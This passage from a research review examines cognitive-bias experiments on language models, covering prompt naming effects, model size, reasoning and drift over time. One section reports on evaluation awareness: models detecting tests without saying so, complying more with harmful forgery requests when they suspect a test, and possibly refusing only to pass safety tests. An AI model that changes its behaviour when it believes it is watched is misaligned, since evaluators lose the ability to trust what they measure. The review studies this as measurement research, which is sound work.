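The named prompt described the model as a participant in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. A model could treat this as an instruction to conform. If so, the 83.3% measures obedience to that instruction and is weak evidence of susceptibility to social pressure. The model tended to state the correct answer before following the group, which fits this explanation well. Bose discusses this possibility and does not claim that the model experiences anything like social pressure.

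The explanation works less well for framing, because the word "framing" doesn't indicate which option to choose, whereas "conformity" describes the expected behaviour. To produce the human pattern from the name alone, the model has to use what it has learned about such experiments to work out which option people tend to choose under each wording. It would still be reproducing a known result rather than being swayed by the wording.

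A wrong-label control would help separate these explanations. The researcher would give the model the conformity task but tell it that the study is about anchoring. If conformity still rose, any mention of a psychology experiment might be enough to cause it. If conformity stayed at zero, the effect would depend on the particular name. PsyAgentBench's design allows this control, but Bose had not run it.

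The name "Asch conformity experiment" identifies a famous study and also names the behaviour it measured. A researcher could test these two cues separately by calling the task "the Asch line experiment" in one prompt and "a conformity task" in another. A strong effect of the first name would suggest that the model is drawing on knowledge of the study, while a strong effect of the second would suggest that it is obeying the word "conformity".

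The unnamed prompts were not entirely neutral either, because they described the task as a routine exercise in perception, estimation or allocation. Calling a task a perception exercise suggests that accuracy matters, which might discourage conformity. A third version that describes the task without saying what kind of exercise it is would show how much of the gap comes from each description.

Results from prompts that don't name the experiment matter more to someone who wants advice from a model, because people do not usually announce that their question is an anchoring experiment. But leaving information out of a prompt can confound the results. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) describes this problem in blind simulations that use GPT-4o mini to estimate consumer demand. If a prompt changes only a product's price, the model may also assume that its quality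 or competitors are different. Researchers should therefore withhold the hypothesis but still state the facts that make a feature irrelevant, such as that an anchor came from a random number generator.

### Copying what people reportedly did

Recall can change a bias score only if reports of human behaviour influence a model's own choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested this in *Mimicry Without Understanding* by putting such reports in prompts to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. They made 100 separate calls per condition to each model.

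In one experiment, the models read that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value and that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure amount of one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units of one or the other. When the sure amount was also 10 units, following people's preference cost nothing, and 37.5% of the simulated participants took the sure amount only if it was in the preferred currency. When the sure amount was 5 units, half the value of the lottery, 17.0% still did so.

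In a second version, the models were told that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. People would choose the larger amount even if the two currencies were worth the same, so this preference isn't evidence that they like Tenits more. Yet the models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models copied human choices without working out what those choices meant. The wording weakens that conclusion, because the models were also told that people "tend to treat them differently", which suggests a preference.

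Another experiment concerned loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. The models accepted or rejected coin tosses that paid $6 for a win and cost between $2 and $7 for a loss. The prompt first described a fictitious experiment, with either 43 or 10,583 participants, in which people had been either loss averse or gain seeking. The table shows the average weight that the models' choices gave to losses relative to gains. A value above 1 indicates loss aversion.

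| Reported behaviour | GPT-4o, 43 people | GPT-4o, 10,583 people | Qwen, 43 people | Qwen, 10,583 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averse | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Gain seeking | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The models' choices changed with the reported behaviour but almost not at all with the number of participants. Yechiam and Tarabeih see this as shallow copying that ignores statistics. But 43 people are enough to establish some of the reported majorities. In the loss-averse version, 75% of them rejected an even bet of $6, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 88%. A sample of five would have been a better test of whether the models take sample size into account.

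In the last experiments, the prompt included the abstract of one of three real meta-analyses of loss aversion, which had reached different conclusions. GPT-4o's weight on losses was 1.79 after the abstract that reported strong loss aversion in people (1.96) and 1.04 after the one that reported hardly any (1.07). Without an abstract it was 1.09. Qwen's weights differed in the same direction but much less, at 1.17 and 1.05. With the full paper instead of the abstract, GPT-4o's weights were 1.52 and 1.08.

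Yechiam and Tarabeih go further than the evidence when they suggest that research on biases could become a self-fulfilling prophecy for language models. The models were instructed to answer "using *only* the information provided below", and a model that follows this instruction has to base its choices on the paper. The experiment also provides little evidence about papers in the training data, which a model may never use when answering a particular question. It does show that a report of human behaviour can shift a model's choices, and that the size of the shift depends on which report the model relies on. If recalling a paper from training works in a similar way, contamination would not have a single, predictable effect on a bias score.

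### Asking a model to be susceptible

A prompt can also ask for bias outright without naming the experiment. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people hold either a simple or a mentally demanding conversation with a chatbot, which then gave them one of six choice problems. Three problems tested framing and three tested status quo bias. The researchers then gave language models the participants' demographic details and earlier conversations, and asked the models to choose as those participants would.

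The simplest prompt was only "You are a participant in a research study." Another instructed the model to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases" and named framing, status quo bias and anchoring. The table compares the effects in people with those in GPT-4.1 after the simple conversation. Effects are given in Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two percentages and ranges from 0 to about 3.14.

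| Problem | People | GPT-4.1, plain prompt | GPT-4.1, asked to be susceptible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing: risky choice | 0.21 | 1.77 | 0.69 |
| Framing: restaurant distance | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| Framing: public transport | 0.23 | 2.22 | 0.35 |
| Status quo: budget | 0.78 | 1.50 | 2.78 |
| Status quo: investment | 0.08 | 0.15 | 2.77 |
| Status quo: college job | 0.46 | 2.78 | 2.19 |

The investment problem is the clearest example of a bias that the prompt created. People showed no significant status quo bias, and neither did GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt, but asking the model to be susceptible produced an effect close to the maximum. Counting both kinds of conversation, people were significantly biased in 6 of 12 cases. GPT-4.1 was biased in 9 with the plain prompt and in 11 when asked to be susceptible, and in five of those 11 people were not.

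Compared with the plain prompt, the request increased the bias effect in three problems and reduced it in the other three. The directions were the same after the demanding conversation. One possible reason is that the prompt containing the request also asked for intuitive and "sometimes irrational" judgments, which could change the control answers as well as the treatment answers.

Even the plain prompt mentioned a research study, so none of these prompts shows how GPT-4.1 behaves when nothing suggests an experiment. The comparison measures the effect of asking for bias when the prompt already suggested a test.

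### How researchers measure test awareness

It is much harder to tell whether a model has recognised a test than whether a prompt names an experiment, which anyone can check. Researchers look for evidence of recognition in the model's answers to direct questions, statements in its reasoning, and contrasts in its behaviour.

Researchers can ask a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench* with 12 models and 746 transcripts. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

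The question itself may make a model suspicious. If it raises suspicion equally for every transcript, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but it may affect some transcripts more than others. A model might also answer dishonestly, which Li and colleagues did not test. They regard the method as an upper limit, reasoning that a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. In a bias study, a correct answer therefore shows only that the model can recognise the experiment when asked, and it may not have done so while choosing a budget.

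How often a model classifies transcripts as tests depends heavily on the question it is asked. GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of the transcripts from two benchmarks as tests when asked about the motivation behind the tasks, but more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked about the tasks' origin. A set of questions that works well for one model can work poorly for another, so Li and colleagues choose up to five questions separately for each model. This gives each model a fair chance to show what it can detect, but it means that different models answer different questions.

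Researchers can look for signs that a model recognises the experiment by reading its reasoning, without asking it anything. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) used another model to search the reasoning of three open models for remarks such as "the user might be testing my compliance". The three models made such remarks in 12% to 23% of cases when given harmful requests written for the study.

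These remarks can be much rarer. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, collected 3,000 answers to an honesty test from each of six open models. For every model, at least 93.9% of the answers contained no sign of awareness. The strictness of the judge may explain part of the difference. Heidari and colleagues told their judge to choose the lower category when in doubt, whereas Abdelnabi and Salem grouped "maybe" with "yes" when they trained a classifier on the remarks.

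Heidari and colleagues found good evidence that a model can detect a test without saying so. In all six models, a signal in the internal activity separated test prompts from ordinary ones (AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer). Across individual prompts, the signal's rank correlation with stated awareness never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value. This is weaker evidence that the two measures are unrelated, because the rarity of the statements limits how high the correlation can go. If 5% of answers contain a statement, even a signal that ranked all of those answers first would reach only about 0.38.

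In a behavioural contrast, researchers change a cue that suggests a test and see whether the model's answers change. Abdelnabi and Salem asked models to carry out harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript, for either a real university or an obviously fictional one. All three models complied more often in the fictional case. QwQ-32B complied 69.7% of the time when the case was fictional and 36.2% when it was real. But forging a transcript from a fictional university is also less harmful, so the models may have complied more often because they judged the consequences to be less serious, not because they suspected a test.

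In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that 35 open models complied with harmful requests 18.0% of the time on average. The rate fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the prompt said that the situation was real. This is a problem for this method, because the two statements should have had opposite effects if the change in behaviour measured test awareness. Both may simply have made the models more cautious.

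Formatting can also produce false signs of awareness. On ordinary chat transcripts, the best of 37 models in the same study reached an AUROC of 0.71 at telling tests from real use. When the researchers varied the format and purpose of the prompts independently, the best score fell to 0.62, and some models that had done fairly well dropped to chance because they had mostly been recognising the look of a benchmark. Items in bias studies often have numbered options and tidy scenarios, so a model could classify them as tests without any knowledge of anchoring.

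The measures also give different rankings of which models are most aware. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across about 35 models, and only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant. With that many models, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.33 to be significant, so weaker correlations may exist. Model size is not a reliable guide to awareness either. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found that the internal signal did not rise uniformly with size in 11 models from three families.

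### Changing awareness directly

Observing that aware answers differ from unaware ones does not show that awareness caused the difference, because the prompts that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways. To get closer to a causal test, Abdelnabi and Salem trained a classifier to detect awareness in a model's internal activity, then edited the model's weights to strengthen or weaken that pattern. These are the rates at which the models carried out harmful tasks involving real universities:

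| Model | Unedited | Awareness weakened | Awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Weakening awareness slightly reduced compliance with harmful requests in two models and doubled it in Qwen3. Strengthening awareness raised compliance substantially in two models and hardly changed it in Qwen3. Editing a model's weights may affect more than awareness, so the exact effect sizes are somewhat uncertain. A suspicious model might also refuse harmful requests in order to pass a safety test. Anchoring and sunk cost questions offer no such obvious way to pass, so the direction of any effect on them is unknown.

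### Why one awareness variable cannot correct the results

A meta-regression that pools bias studies can't reliably adjust for test awareness by including it as a moderator. The moderator has a single coefficient, so the adjustment assumes that awareness shifts every study's result by the same amount in the same direction.

PsyAgentBench's framing results show how a single adjustment for naming the experiment can fail. On the disease problem, naming the experiment raised the framing effect from 0.02 to 0.62 without a persona, but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.32 with the sceptical persona. A regression with one variable for naming would estimate its effect as +0.12, the average of the two changes (+0.60 and −0.36). Subtracting 0.12 from the two named results gives 0.50 and −0.44, although both effects were close to zero when the experiment was not named. The adjustment leaves most of the distortion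 in the first result and increases it in the second.

A regression can allow the effect of naming to differ by bias, model and persona, but it then needs far more data. At ten studies per coefficient, three biases and four models would require about 120 studies, even before personas are included.

Test awareness is harder to adjust for than naming because studies measure it in different ways and get conflicting results. The same model could score 80% when asked directly and 5% when researchers search its reasoning for signs of awareness. The treatment may also cause the awareness. If an odd anchor makes a model suspicious and the suspicion changes its answer, adjusting for awareness removes part of the anchor's effect. Whether that part belongs in the estimate depends on whether real users would include such odd numbers in their questions.

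Running the same items with and without the name in a single study avoids most of these problems. Researchers can also add new items alongside the famous ones and record each item's publication date and the model's training cutoff, since an item published after the cutoff cannot be in the training data. An analyst could then separately pool the results from new items run without the name, and treat the change caused by naming as a separate effect.

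## How model size, training and reasoning change the result

Studies can disagree because they test different models or word their prompts differently. Models differ in size, age, training and how much they reason before answering, and developers usually change several of these at once. This makes it hard to explain why two models differ in bias, though the difference itself is easy to show.

### Older, smaller and larger models

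*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models released between 2022 and 2024: a large model, a smaller one and an older one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The large models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. Each model answered 16 questions from classic psychology experiments 100 times at a temperature of 0.5.

Ten questions test beliefs, such as estimates of probability, and have answers that follow from logic or statistics. The other six test preferences, such as attitudes to risk. The standard for these is expected utility theory, in which people value each possible outcome by the wealth it leaves them with and weight that value by the outcome's probability.

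In one preference question, the model is asked to imagine receiving $1,000 and to choose between another $500 for certain and a coin toss for $1,000 or nothing. It is then asked to imagine receiving $2,000 and to choose between losing $500 for certain and a coin toss to lose $1,000 or nothing. Including the initial money, both choices are between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people choose the certain amount the first time and gamble the second time, so Bini and colleagues count that combination as human-like. They count choosing the certain amount both times as rational and everything else as "other".

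Gambling both times counts as "other" even though it is just as consistent, so a model can give fewer rational answers without becoming more biased.

The next table shows how the shares of rational and human-like answers changed, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Comparison | Questions | Rational answers | Human-like answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models against older | Preferences | −23.1 (11.6) | +27.3 (12.6) |
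| | Beliefs | +40.9 (12.5) | −33.3 (10.2) |
| Larger models against smaller | Preferences | −33.1 (9.1) | +21.6 (13.2) |
| | Beliefs | +23.9 (9.0) | −15.7 (7.3) |

Newer and larger models answered belief questions more rationally. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, compared with five for Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for Gemini 1.0 Pro. But they answered preference questions less rationally and more like humans. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 2 to one.

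Bini and colleagues conclude that preference answers become more human-like as models become newer or larger, but the increase with size is not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Larger models gave fewer rational answers, and about a third of that drop was replaced by "other" answers rather than human-like ones. On a question about how people weigh small probabilities, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro never gave either the rational or the human-like answer.

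Bini and colleagues rightly cluster the standard errors by question, but with only six preference questions, the threshold for significance rises from 1.96 to 2.57 standard errors. The only preference result that still passes is that larger models give fewer rational answers. Three of the four belief results pass the corresponding threshold for ten questions, so the evidence about beliefs is stronger.

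The comparison between generations is also partly a comparison of sizes. According to unofficial estimates in the paper, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro each have about a trillion parameters, while the models they replaced have 100 to 200 billion. Only the two Llama models are the same size. The comparison of sizes uses GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, although OpenAI released GPT-4o a year later and has not published its size.

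Some models may have already known the answer to the anchoring question, which comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro always answered it rationally, Llama 3 70B always gave the human-like answer, and Claude 3 Opus gave it 57% of the time.

Two further experiments used charts, which only six of the models could read. In one, models forecast a series in which part of each value carries over to the next. People overestimate how much carries over, and so did the smaller models. The larger models estimated the carryover almost correctly when forecasting one step ahead, but overestimated it when forecasting five steps ahead. Describing the process in more detail made their one-step forecasts more biased, although it doesn't affect people's forecasts.

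In the other experiment, models looked at share price charts and decided how much to invest. People invest more when the returns that stand out in the chart are high. Bini and colleagues report that larger models behaved more like people, but this was mostly because the effect of these returns moved closer to zero. It was −0.030 in the smaller Gemini model and −0.008 in the larger one. In the GPT models it was −0.011 and −0.002, a difference that was not significant. Only Claude's larger model showed a clear effect in the same direction as people, at +0.017.

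### Telling a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues also tried to reduce the biases with instructions. Asking models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions, but only the first increase was significant at the 5% level. Asking them to think of themselves as real-world retail investors lowered the share of rational answers by 3.9 points on preference questions and had no detectable effect on beliefs.

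The rational-investor prompt also made models more likely to describe their reasoning as analytical and to report high confidence. After adjusting for both reports, the effect on preference questions fell from 4.3 points to about 0.1. Bini and colleagues take this as evidence of how the prompt works. But the models gave these reports in the same response as the choice, so the prompt may have changed the choice and the reports separately.

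Two longer prompts kept the rational-investor sentence. One added four steps for calculating expected utility. The other added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on how people deviate from expected utility, and told the model to avoid those mistakes. The results cover three questions, on gains and losses, loss aversion and the weighting of probabilities.

| Prompt | Compared with | Rational answers | Human-like answers |
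|---|---|---|---|
| Rational-investor sentence | Plain prompt | +4.0 | −2.7 |
| Sentence and four-step procedure | Sentence alone | −9.9 | +8.7 |
| Sentence and summary of human biases | Sentence alone | −28.7 | +20.4 |

The four-step procedure had no significant effect. The summary was meant to make answers more rational but made them much less so. The loss is about 25 points compared with the plain prompt, because the sentence alone had gained 4 points. The increase in human-like answers is less certain, at 1.9 standard errors and with only three questions.

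Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information hinders the models. The models may instead have copied the behaviour described in the summary, as GPT-4o and Qwen did when Yechiam and Tarabeih described people's choices to them. A summary of the same length on an unrelated subject would help separate these explanations.

Most of the 16 questions are the only test of their bias, so the results may depend on the particular question. Keshavarz, Seagraves and Sirmans used a broader design in *Artificially Biased Intelligence* (2026), a study of financial decisions. According to LeCompte's *AIs Only Human?* (2026), they gave 48 models 25 pairs of prompts for each of 11 biases to test whether bias varies with a model's intelligence and whether users can suppress it.

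### Requested and actual reasoning

Psychologists often attribute biases to fast, intuitive judgment, which slower thinking can correct. If reasoning models work similarly, more reasoning should reduce their biases. Kraishan tested this prediction on 30 items from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases.

The study compared four reasoning models with counterparts that answered without reasoning. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, the counterpart was the same model with reasoning switched off. Reasoning cannot be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Thinking, so Kraishan compared them with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct, which may also differ from them in other ways.

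Kraishan set limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens and recorded how many tokens each call used. These are the averages:

| Model | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

All the calls went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to different providers. Claude stayed within the limits on reasoning tokens and usually stopped well before reaching them. For OpenAI's models, OpenRouter converts a token limit into a general effort level, and GPT-5.1 produced almost the same amount of reasoning at all three limits, even though the highest was eight times the lowest. The limits were not enforced for the other two models, and 79% of DeepSeek-R1's calls and 52% of Qwen's exceeded the lowest one. Recording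 only the limits would therefore have misrepresented how much the models reasoned.

In all four families, the reasoning model had a slightly larger bias magnitude than its counterpart. To test the difference, Kraishan averaged the four families for each item, which left 30 independent numbers. The mean difference was +0.031, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074 (p = .157), so reasoning models were not reliably more or less biased. A large benefit from reasoning is unlikely, because the lower end of the interval is a reduction of only 0.010, compared with magnitudes of 0.24 to 0.29 for the non-reasoning OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen models.

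This result concerns whether a model reasons at all. To study the effect of how much it reasons, Kraishan estimated how the magnitude changed with each doubling of the tokens used. For Claude, the estimate was +0.003, which is not significant and adds up to about 0.03 between no reasoning and 620 tokens.

GPT-5.1's estimate was +0.008, which was significant in a mixed model (p = .018) but not in an item-level test (p = .184). This estimate mainly compares reasoning with no reasoning, because the amount of reasoning hardly varied otherwise. Qwen's estimate was −0.066, which would be a substantial benefit if real, but it was not distinguishable from zero (p = .213). The study therefore provides fair evidence that a few hundred tokens of reasoning did not help Claude, but little evidence about much longer reasoning.

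Reasoning models have appeared less biased in other studies. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest anchoring index of the eleven models that Huang, Bie and colleagues tested. Kraishan reports that Knipper and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B resisted framing better than other models, but had no similar advantage on other biases. However, the models compared in these studies differ in much more than reasoning, so switching reasoning on and off in the same model is a better test.

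### Six biases with five items each

Kraishan also calculated a signed score for each bias, where a positive score is supposed to mean the human direction.

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 | .037 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | .010 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | .197 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | .227 |
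| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 | .256 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 | .256 |

The 85 scores behind each average come from the same five items, so Kraishan tested the five item averages. For anchoring, the mean is 5.0 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about .007. Because there are six biases, Kraishan applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next smallest by five, and so on. This raises the p-value for anchoring to .037.

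The intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the five items, and they are probably too narrow with so few items. That helps explain why the interval for escalation of commitment excludes zero even though the item-level test is not significant after correction.

All seven models had positive scores for anchoring and negative scores for framing, escalation, confirmation bias and loss aversion. The four models that Kraishan ran at several limits supplied 14 of the 17 scores for each item, so the averages mostly describe those four.

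Asking models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five items, but only by 0.015 on average (p = .057). Kraishan added this instruction to the treatment prompt but not the control prompt, so the instruction alone might have changed the answers, even without an anchor.

### Why the new scores disagree with the benchmark

Malberg and colleagues found an average framing score of about +0.41 on the items Kraishan drew from. Kraishan gives three possible reasons for the disagreement, though the data cannot show which of them matters: Kraishan's study averaged ten answers at a temperature of 1 instead of taking one answer at 0, used only five items per bias, and tested newer models.

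Kraishan argues that the choice of items alone would not produce the same reversal in all seven models. But all seven answered the same items, so five unusual items could push them all in the same direction. The possible sign error in Kraishan's formula would have the same effect. The benchmark was also public before some of the newer models came out, so their training data may include its items.

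Anyone with the benchmark's original answers could narrow down the cause of the reversal without querying a model. They could apply Kraishan's formula to the older models' answers on the same five items. If the framing scores turn negative, the formula or the items explain the reversal. If the scores stay positive, the newer models or the different sampling settings are more likely causes.

The reversal in loss aversion may have a separate explanation. Kraishan points out that a model that simply chose the option with the higher average payoff would produce the same result. Such a model would be risk-neutral rather than biased in the opposite direction from humans.

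### What tuning adds or removes

The further training that turns a base model into a chatbot can increase or reduce its biases. According to Kraishan, Itzhak and colleagues showed in *Instructed to Bias* (2024) that instruction tuning can introduce biases that the base model lacked. Hagendorff and colleagues found the opposite trend on their reflection puzzles, where the typical human mistake disappeared between a late version of GPT-3 and ChatGPT-4. Those models also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning.

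Two later studies use training on human feedback to explain opposite results. Bini and colleagues suspect that it makes models' preferences more human-like, while Kraishan suspects that it has pushed newer models past neutrality into the opposite bias. Neither study tests its explanation by comparing a model before and after this training, and all twelve of Bini and colleagues' models had received it.

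The simplest way to test the effect of tuning is to give the same items to a base model and its tuned version. Base models often answer questions badly, so it is better to compare the probabilities of the possible answers than the written replies.

This comparison doesn't show how much a tuned model's biases come from its original training, known as pretraining. To find out, researchers can tune two different base models separately on each of two datasets. Pretraining is the main source if models with the same base have similar biases, and tuning is the main source if models tuned on the same dataset do. Repeating the tuning with different random settings shows how much the biases vary by chance.

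### Models that change behind a fixed name

Even a study that names its model exactly may be hard to repeat, because the provider can change the model behind that name. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* describes an early case from 2023, when researchers found that GPT-4's answers had changed considerably between March and June. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence of a decline in its abilities, which slightly different prompts could still bring out. A change in behaviour is still a problem for bias research, because bias scores measure behaviour.

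Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated an experiment after exactly a year. Models read a start-up pitch and decided how much to invest, while the founder's name and university varied. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 invested more when the founder had attended an elite university. In the repeat, the same dated version of GPT-4.1 showed an effect about four fifths as large, even though the prompts were identical.

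The cause is unknown. A change of model is hard to rule out, because in 2025 Facchini's program did not record which model the provider reported using. Facchini could not repeat the test on the other three original models, because two had been retired and the third was no longer available through the same service. A model's name can also keep working after the model has been replaced. From October 2026, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

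The preference for elite founders appeared in every model at every date, but its size varied. This is a social bias, so it may not be a good guide to anchoring or sunk cost. Facchini also cites a more relevant study by Chen and colleagues (2025), which found that GPT-3.5's answers on 18 decision biases were largely consistent between an early and a late version. Updates can therefore change a bias score, but do not always do so.

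### How long findings last

Replacing a model with a new generation usually changes results more than updating it does. Queen and Zou (2026) of Stanford University, in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend in effect size by model release date. They called a finding expired if the trend put the effect for September 2026 at no more than a fifth of its original size.

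By that standard, 22 findings (44%) had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had strengthened. Most expired findings were failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or inventing references. In one original study, 55% of ChatGPT's references were fake, whereas recent models rarely invent any. Most of the findings that lasted concerned preferences and judgment. For example, models that judge text had become more likely to favour their own writing.

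Similarly, Bini and colleagues found that newer models did better on questions with correct answers but not on questions about preferences. However, the 50 findings range from security weaknesses to cultural biases, so the 44% does not estimate the share of cognitive biases that have disappeared.

A Russian news report by Губайловский (2026) on Queen and Zou's study, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, gives an average lifespan of about 16 months for findings about model weaknesses. The shortest was a month and a half, for the finding that models overthink simple arithmetic. Queen and Zou estimated lifespans only for findings that had expired, so including those that still hold would make the average longer. According to the same report, about 60% of the weaknesses were still noticeable two years after publication.

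Studies of language models are often out of date when they are published. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. Of the 2026 publications whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after that successor. This figure excludes publications whose newest model had not yet been replaced, so it somewhat overstates the problem.

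Faster peer review would help only a little. Of the journal articles with usable dates that were published after the tested model's successor came out, 80.6% were already out of date when the journal received them. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) cites an April 2026 paper that drew conclusions about generative AI in general from tests of GPT-4o.

### Pooling different generations

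An average pooled across studies of older and newer models can misrepresent current models. Suppose there are ten equally precise studies of one bias. Four tested 2023 models and found an effect of 0.40, three tested 2024 models and found 0.20, two tested 2025 models and found 0.10, and one tested a 2026 model and found no effect. The average is 0.24, although the newest model shows no bias. Even if ten more studies of 2026 models found no effect, the average would be 0.12.

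A meta-analysis should include time as a moderator, measured by the model's release date rather than the paper's publication date, because a paper published in 2026 may have tested a model from 2024. The test date and exact model version also matter, because the provider may have changed the model between its release and the test. Models with downloadable weights are useful because researchers can keep a copy and run new items on the same model years later.

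Comparing models by release date can show a trend but not its cause. Newer models tend to have been trained differently, more of them reason before answering, and more of them may have seen the test. Model size can't replace these details, since Knipper and colleagues found that it mattered for some biases and hardly at all for others. Queen and Zou gave models from several years the same items under the same conditions, which at least removes differences between research teams and prompts.

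The newest models in these studies differ considerably by subject:

| Study | Recent models tested | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Bini and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Preferences and beliefs |
| Kraishan | GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Six cognitive biases |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash | Human studies, including framing and anchoring |
| Facchini | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Preference for some start-up founders |
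| Queen and Zou | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50 findings on many topics |

The three studies that focus on classic biases do not include the late-2026 models in the last two rows, and several of the newer models they include are their developers' smaller ones. A manager who asks one of the latest large models about a failing project can therefore get only indirect guidance from these studies.

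## What the studies show for each bias

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a meta-analysis of cognitive bias experiments on language models. The closest substitutes are narrative reviews and large benchmarks that test many models with the same design. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, reviews earlier experiments on several biases and finds mixed patterns across model families and prompting methods, but does not combine the results. No bias therefore has a pooled estimate, and the separate results are on different scales.

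The tutorial by Schedl and colleagues raises a problem that would carry over into a future meta-analysis. Researchers often borrow one particular kind of set-up from psychology, and that choice affects how well people do. For example, people make better use of base rates (how common something is to begin with) when a problem gives counts instead of percentages, so a comparison that used only percentages would make people look worse next to a model.

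### The anchoring experiments

Anchoring has the most studies and the widest disagreement. In 2023, Shaki and colleagues found no anchoring effect when they had GPT-3 estimate the length of random strings, each 40 to 60 symbols long. The prompt was computer code. In the first version, one line set a variable to the anchor and the next measured the string. Small anchors ranged from 10 to 29, and large ones from 71 to 90.

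The anchoring index, which is the change in the average estimate divided by the average distance between the anchors (61), was between 0.00 and −0.06 for the four versions, so even the statistically significant reversals were tiny. GPT-3's estimates also had plenty of room to rise in the first version, where they were about 41 and the strings averaged 50 symbols.

The design may explain the result. Programs contain many variables unrelated to the next line. The prompt also never asked GPT-3 to compare the anchor with the length, whereas Tversky and Kahneman asked their participants to make that kind of comparison. In two versions, the anchor was another string with its true length, and a string may look shorter next to a long one.

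Later studies mostly found anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025) asked five models to set the launch price of a new smartwatch. Across 200 queries, its anchoring index was 13.1% for GPT-4o and 5.7% for GPT-4.5, and the anchor made no difference to the other three models. The study tested only one product, so it is weak evidence about prices in general.

*Anchors in the Machine* found that the probabilities in six open models mostly shifted towards the anchor, though the size of the shift varied a lot between models. It used alternative questions and anchors to reduce the chance that the models had memorised the material. It also calculated each prompt field's Banzhaf value, which is the average change in the output from adding that field to each possible combination of the other fields. A larger shift in the answer did not always go with a larger Banzhaf value for the anchor,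 so the two measures are not interchangeable.

In some experiments the anchor is relevant to the task. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, simulated price negotiations and told the seller to use anchoring. Anchoring influenced the models much as it influences people, though it influenced reasoning models less. But a buyer can infer something about what the seller hopes to get from an opening price, so responding to it may be ordinary negotiation rather than bias.

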